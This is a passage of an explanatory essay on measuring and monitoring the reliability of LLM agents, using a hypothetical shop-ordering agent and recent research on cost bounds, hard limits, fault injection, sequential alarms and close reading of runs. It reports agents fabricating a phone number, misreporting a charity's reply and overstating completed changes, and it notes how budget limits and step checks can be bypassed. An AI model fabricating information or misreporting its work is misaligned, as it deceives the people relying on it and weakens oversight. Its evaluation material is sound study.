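The 97.5% is an average over all the sets of 39 runs she might have collected, and her set may have been unusually cheap. If the runs are independent, there is a 14% chance (0.95³⁹) that fewer than 95% of future runs will cost $310 or less. To be 95% confident that at least 97.5% of future runs will cost no more than the most expensive earlier run, she needs 119 earlier runs. The guarantee also weakens over several months, since the chance that the next 12 runs all cost $310 or less may be as low as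 39/51, or 76%.

She has to apply the method to whole runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that separate bounds for each step give no guarantee for the trajectory, because the steps depend on one another and the agent's actions change what comes next. Even if each day's bound held with probability 97.5%, the chance of at least one failing over 30 days could be as high as 75%.

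An update can break exchangeability immediately, since the new model may write longer notes and cost more. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of a similar problem when engineers revise a controller's safety margins, because the controller then behaves differently. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the model and questions stayed the same, but researchers had calibrated the model while it answered alone, and the guarantee failed once it could read other agents' answers. The 39 grocery runs likewise provide no guarantee for a month in which a rival's agent starts sending messages.

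A changed environment can also make a bound too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026) calibrated cost bounds on short conversations and applied them to long ones. The bounds covered 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%, so the system would have rejected work that was within budget. An adaptive method restored coverage to 90.0% by adjusting the bound after each case. At the rate used there, standard adaptive conformal inference raises its target coverage by 1.8 percentage points after each miss and lowers it by 0.2 points after each success, so the changes balance when one case in ten is a miss. This controls average coverage over many cases, but it can't prevent the first expensive run after an update because it adjusts only after seeing the cost.

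### Limits that hold on every path

For some losses, even a 2.5% chance is too high. Suppose the software around the agent rejects any order that would leave less than $500 in the account. If the balance starts above $500 and only orders can reduce it, it can't fall below $500, whatever text the model produces. This holds without any forecast of the agent's behavior, and it still holds if the model is replaced. But it fails if money can leave by another route, such as an automatic daily fee, so the check has to cover every kind of payment.

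*Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes hard limits, which an outside program enforces, from soft limits, which appear only in the agent's instructions. A program can enforce a limit on the number of calls exactly by counting them. Token limits are less exact because a call's total is available only when the call ends, so the last call can push the agent over its budget. A provider's cap on the length of each reply limits the excess.

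Where the limit is enforced also matters. According to *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 budget overruns, other code can bypass a limit in the operator's own program. A provider's cap on a whole session is harder to bypass, but it can't cover spending across several providers or divide a session's budget among agents.

A limit can also change the success rate. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), agents completed 63.0% to 82.4% of software repairs under caps tight enough to matter, depending on the cap. A sentence with no useful content raised success by 7.2 percentage points, and telling agents about the budget helped no more than that. The shopkeeper's 40 runs should therefore have the same cap and the same instructions as the real shop.

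Software can also check every step against the rules and block violations, such as an order to an unapproved supplier. The effect on task success varies. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that such checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but agents often ran out of turns before finding a permitted alternative. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), however, found that blocking a forbidden change could raise the success rate, because the change would have altered the records in a way that prevented the agent from completing the task.

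These checks guarantee only what their rules cover. If a rule limits each order to 60 cartons of milk, an agent can still fill the storeroom by placing ten permitted orders. A limit on the running total would prevent this, but other harmful sequences may be harder to anticipate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the most practical monitors give guarantees for only one step or a short sequence of steps. Model checking, which examines the possible sequences of states, can verify more complex rules but becomes impractical when there are too many states. A check that only blocks actions also can't ensure that the agent does anything useful, since an agent that never orders milk would obey every spending rule.

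### Stress tests with faults and shocks

Ordinary months may contain few of the events that cause failures. Netflix popularised the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a working system to see whether the rest keeps working, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied it to agents. The shopkeeper could run the same simulated morning with and without a fault, such as a missing delivery, and compare the results.

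Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, intercepted tools' replies to agents with a program that could delay, alter or drop them. They based the mixture of faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and changes in public tool software. They tested two models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on 25 tasks using three kinds of agent software. They ran each combination of model, task and software three times under each of three conditions, for 1,350 runs in total.

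With faults, the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished more than 90% of the runs, so an operator who checked only whether they had finished would have missed most of the decline. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but both belong to the same open-weight family, so this result may not hold for larger models in general.

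The 60% drop also reflects the faults themselves, not only poor judgement. About 91% of the faults in the mixture continue until someone repairs them, and if a necessary tool never works, even a perfect agent can only report the problem. Iannillo and colleagues call the mixture a stress profile because persistent faults are overrepresented in public reports, which also don't show how often faults occur in normal use. The shopkeeper would have to weight the results by how often each fault really occurs before using them in a forecast.

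Plausible errors are harder for agents to handle than obvious ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 12 kinds of fault. The agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool malfunctioned, but just under half of those in which it returned bad data.

Evaluators need to record when each piece of evidence arrives, because an agent that accepts false data may not yet have seen evidence against it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sometimes blocked a change to an airline reservation while the tool reported success. An agent could discover this by rereading the reservation, but it might do so only after telling the customer that the change had gone through. In 44 of 1,191 runs with four kinds of fault, an agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the disputed fact in only 17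 of the 44 runs. The other 27 are evidence that the error spread, but not that the agent disregarded evidence it already had.

### Monitoring with repeated looks

Once the agent is running the real shop, the owner will want to check the 85% forecast every month. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary 5% test is valid only when the number of runs is fixed in advance. If she tests at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

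A sequential test allows for repeated looks. To compare 85% with a feared rate of 70%, she starts a score at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.30/0.15 = 2, and each success by 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.82. If the true rate is 85%, the expected multiplier is

0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.8235 ≈ 1,

so the score has no tendency to rise on average. Ville's inequality then gives

P(score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the alarm is set at a score of 20, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often she checks. Eight failures in the first 20 months would raise the score to about 25 and set off the alarm, but seven would leave it at 10. Related methods let an evaluator stop testing as soon as an estimate is precise enough. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to test models with fewer questions.

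This test is slow for a single shop. If the success rate fell to 70% on the first day, the alarm would take more than 40 months on average to sound. A daily measure, such as the number of rejected orders, would give evidence sooner, though she would have to account for dependence between days. The score also tends to grow whenever the true rate is below about 78%, which is within her original interval of 71% to 93%. An alarm could therefore mean that the agent has changed or that its first 40 runs were lucky.

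A long period of good performance also makes a later decline slower to detect. After 100 months at 85%, the score would typically be about 0.002, and a decline would take a long time to raise it to 20. Change-point methods solve this by not letting the score fall below its starting value, but they need a higher threshold to keep false alarms rare. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends such alarms for deployed systems. After an alarm, the operator may have to suspend earlier guarantees and rebuild them from new data.

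*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea within a run. After every step, it estimates how much more likely the monitor's scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. It sets the alarm threshold from earlier successful runs, as the shopkeeper did with her 99 profitable months. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of successful runs will set off an alarm, an operator needs at least 59 earlier successful runs. With her 34, the shopkeeper could set a limit of about 8.4% at best. The guarantee covers only false alarms. The share of failing runs it catches depends on how informative the monitor's scores are.

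### Close reading of a few long runs

All of these methods require the evaluator to know what to count. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for studying a few long, realistic tasks by reading the records closely. Benchmarks can overstate ability because developers can train for tasks that are precise enough to score automatically. They can also understate it when an agent fails because of an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. In an open-world evaluation, a person can remove the obstacle and record the intervention.

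For their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because the agent had made a mistake. It had lost track of where it had stored its login details. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

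The records also showed behaviour that a pass result alone would have hidden. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for help. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged the invention. While waiting for a reply, the agent also found a cheaper way to check for one, cutting its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour without being asked.

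Kozobarich found a more gradual failure in the AI Village. Agents had offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and the charity politely declined. The agents recorded the reply in memory as a sign of the tool's value, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that the charity used it to check more than 100 million people. A reader can trace this error through the agents' notes but not from a final count of emails sent.

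The main objection is that so few runs can't establish success rates. One success in one attempt gives a 95% interval of 21% to 100%. Forty app runs would cost about $40,000, and 40 runs of Anthropic's C compiler experiment, at about $20,000 each, would cost about $800,000. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank agents or measure their reliability, but defend the tests as early evidence of what agents can do under favourable conditions, for which one well-documented success can be enough.

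Close reading can also improve the larger test. After reading about the phone number, the shopkeeper could add "invents information for a supplier" to her definition of failure and count it in her next 40 runs. Kapoor and colleagues also advise evaluators to state what a success would show, do trial runs, monitor the agent live, and publish every intervention, the costs and the full records. Readers can then check whether the agent or its helpers did the work.

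### Renewing the evidence

Pan and colleagues treat reliability evidence as temporary. They recommend that operators record any change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow and retest whatever it might affect. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and predictability before an agent moves beyond a pilot, but warn that an agent can meet these minimums and still pursue the wrong goals.

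Field records also need a measure of exposure, such as hours worked or tool calls made. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with tests of self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles compared with 0.083 for Waymo. Incident descriptions could help to identify causes, but calculating a rate also requires mileage.

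Retesting requires enough runs to detect a decline. If the updated grocery agent succeeds in 30 of 40 new months, compared with 34 of 40 before, the drop of ten percentage points has a margin of error of about 17 points. Giving both versions the same 40 starting conditions makes the comparison more precise. But even if four months changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, a permutation test that swaps the version labels within each pair would give a one-sided p-value of 1/16, or about 6%. The shopkeeper would need more runs before concluding that the update had made the agent worse.
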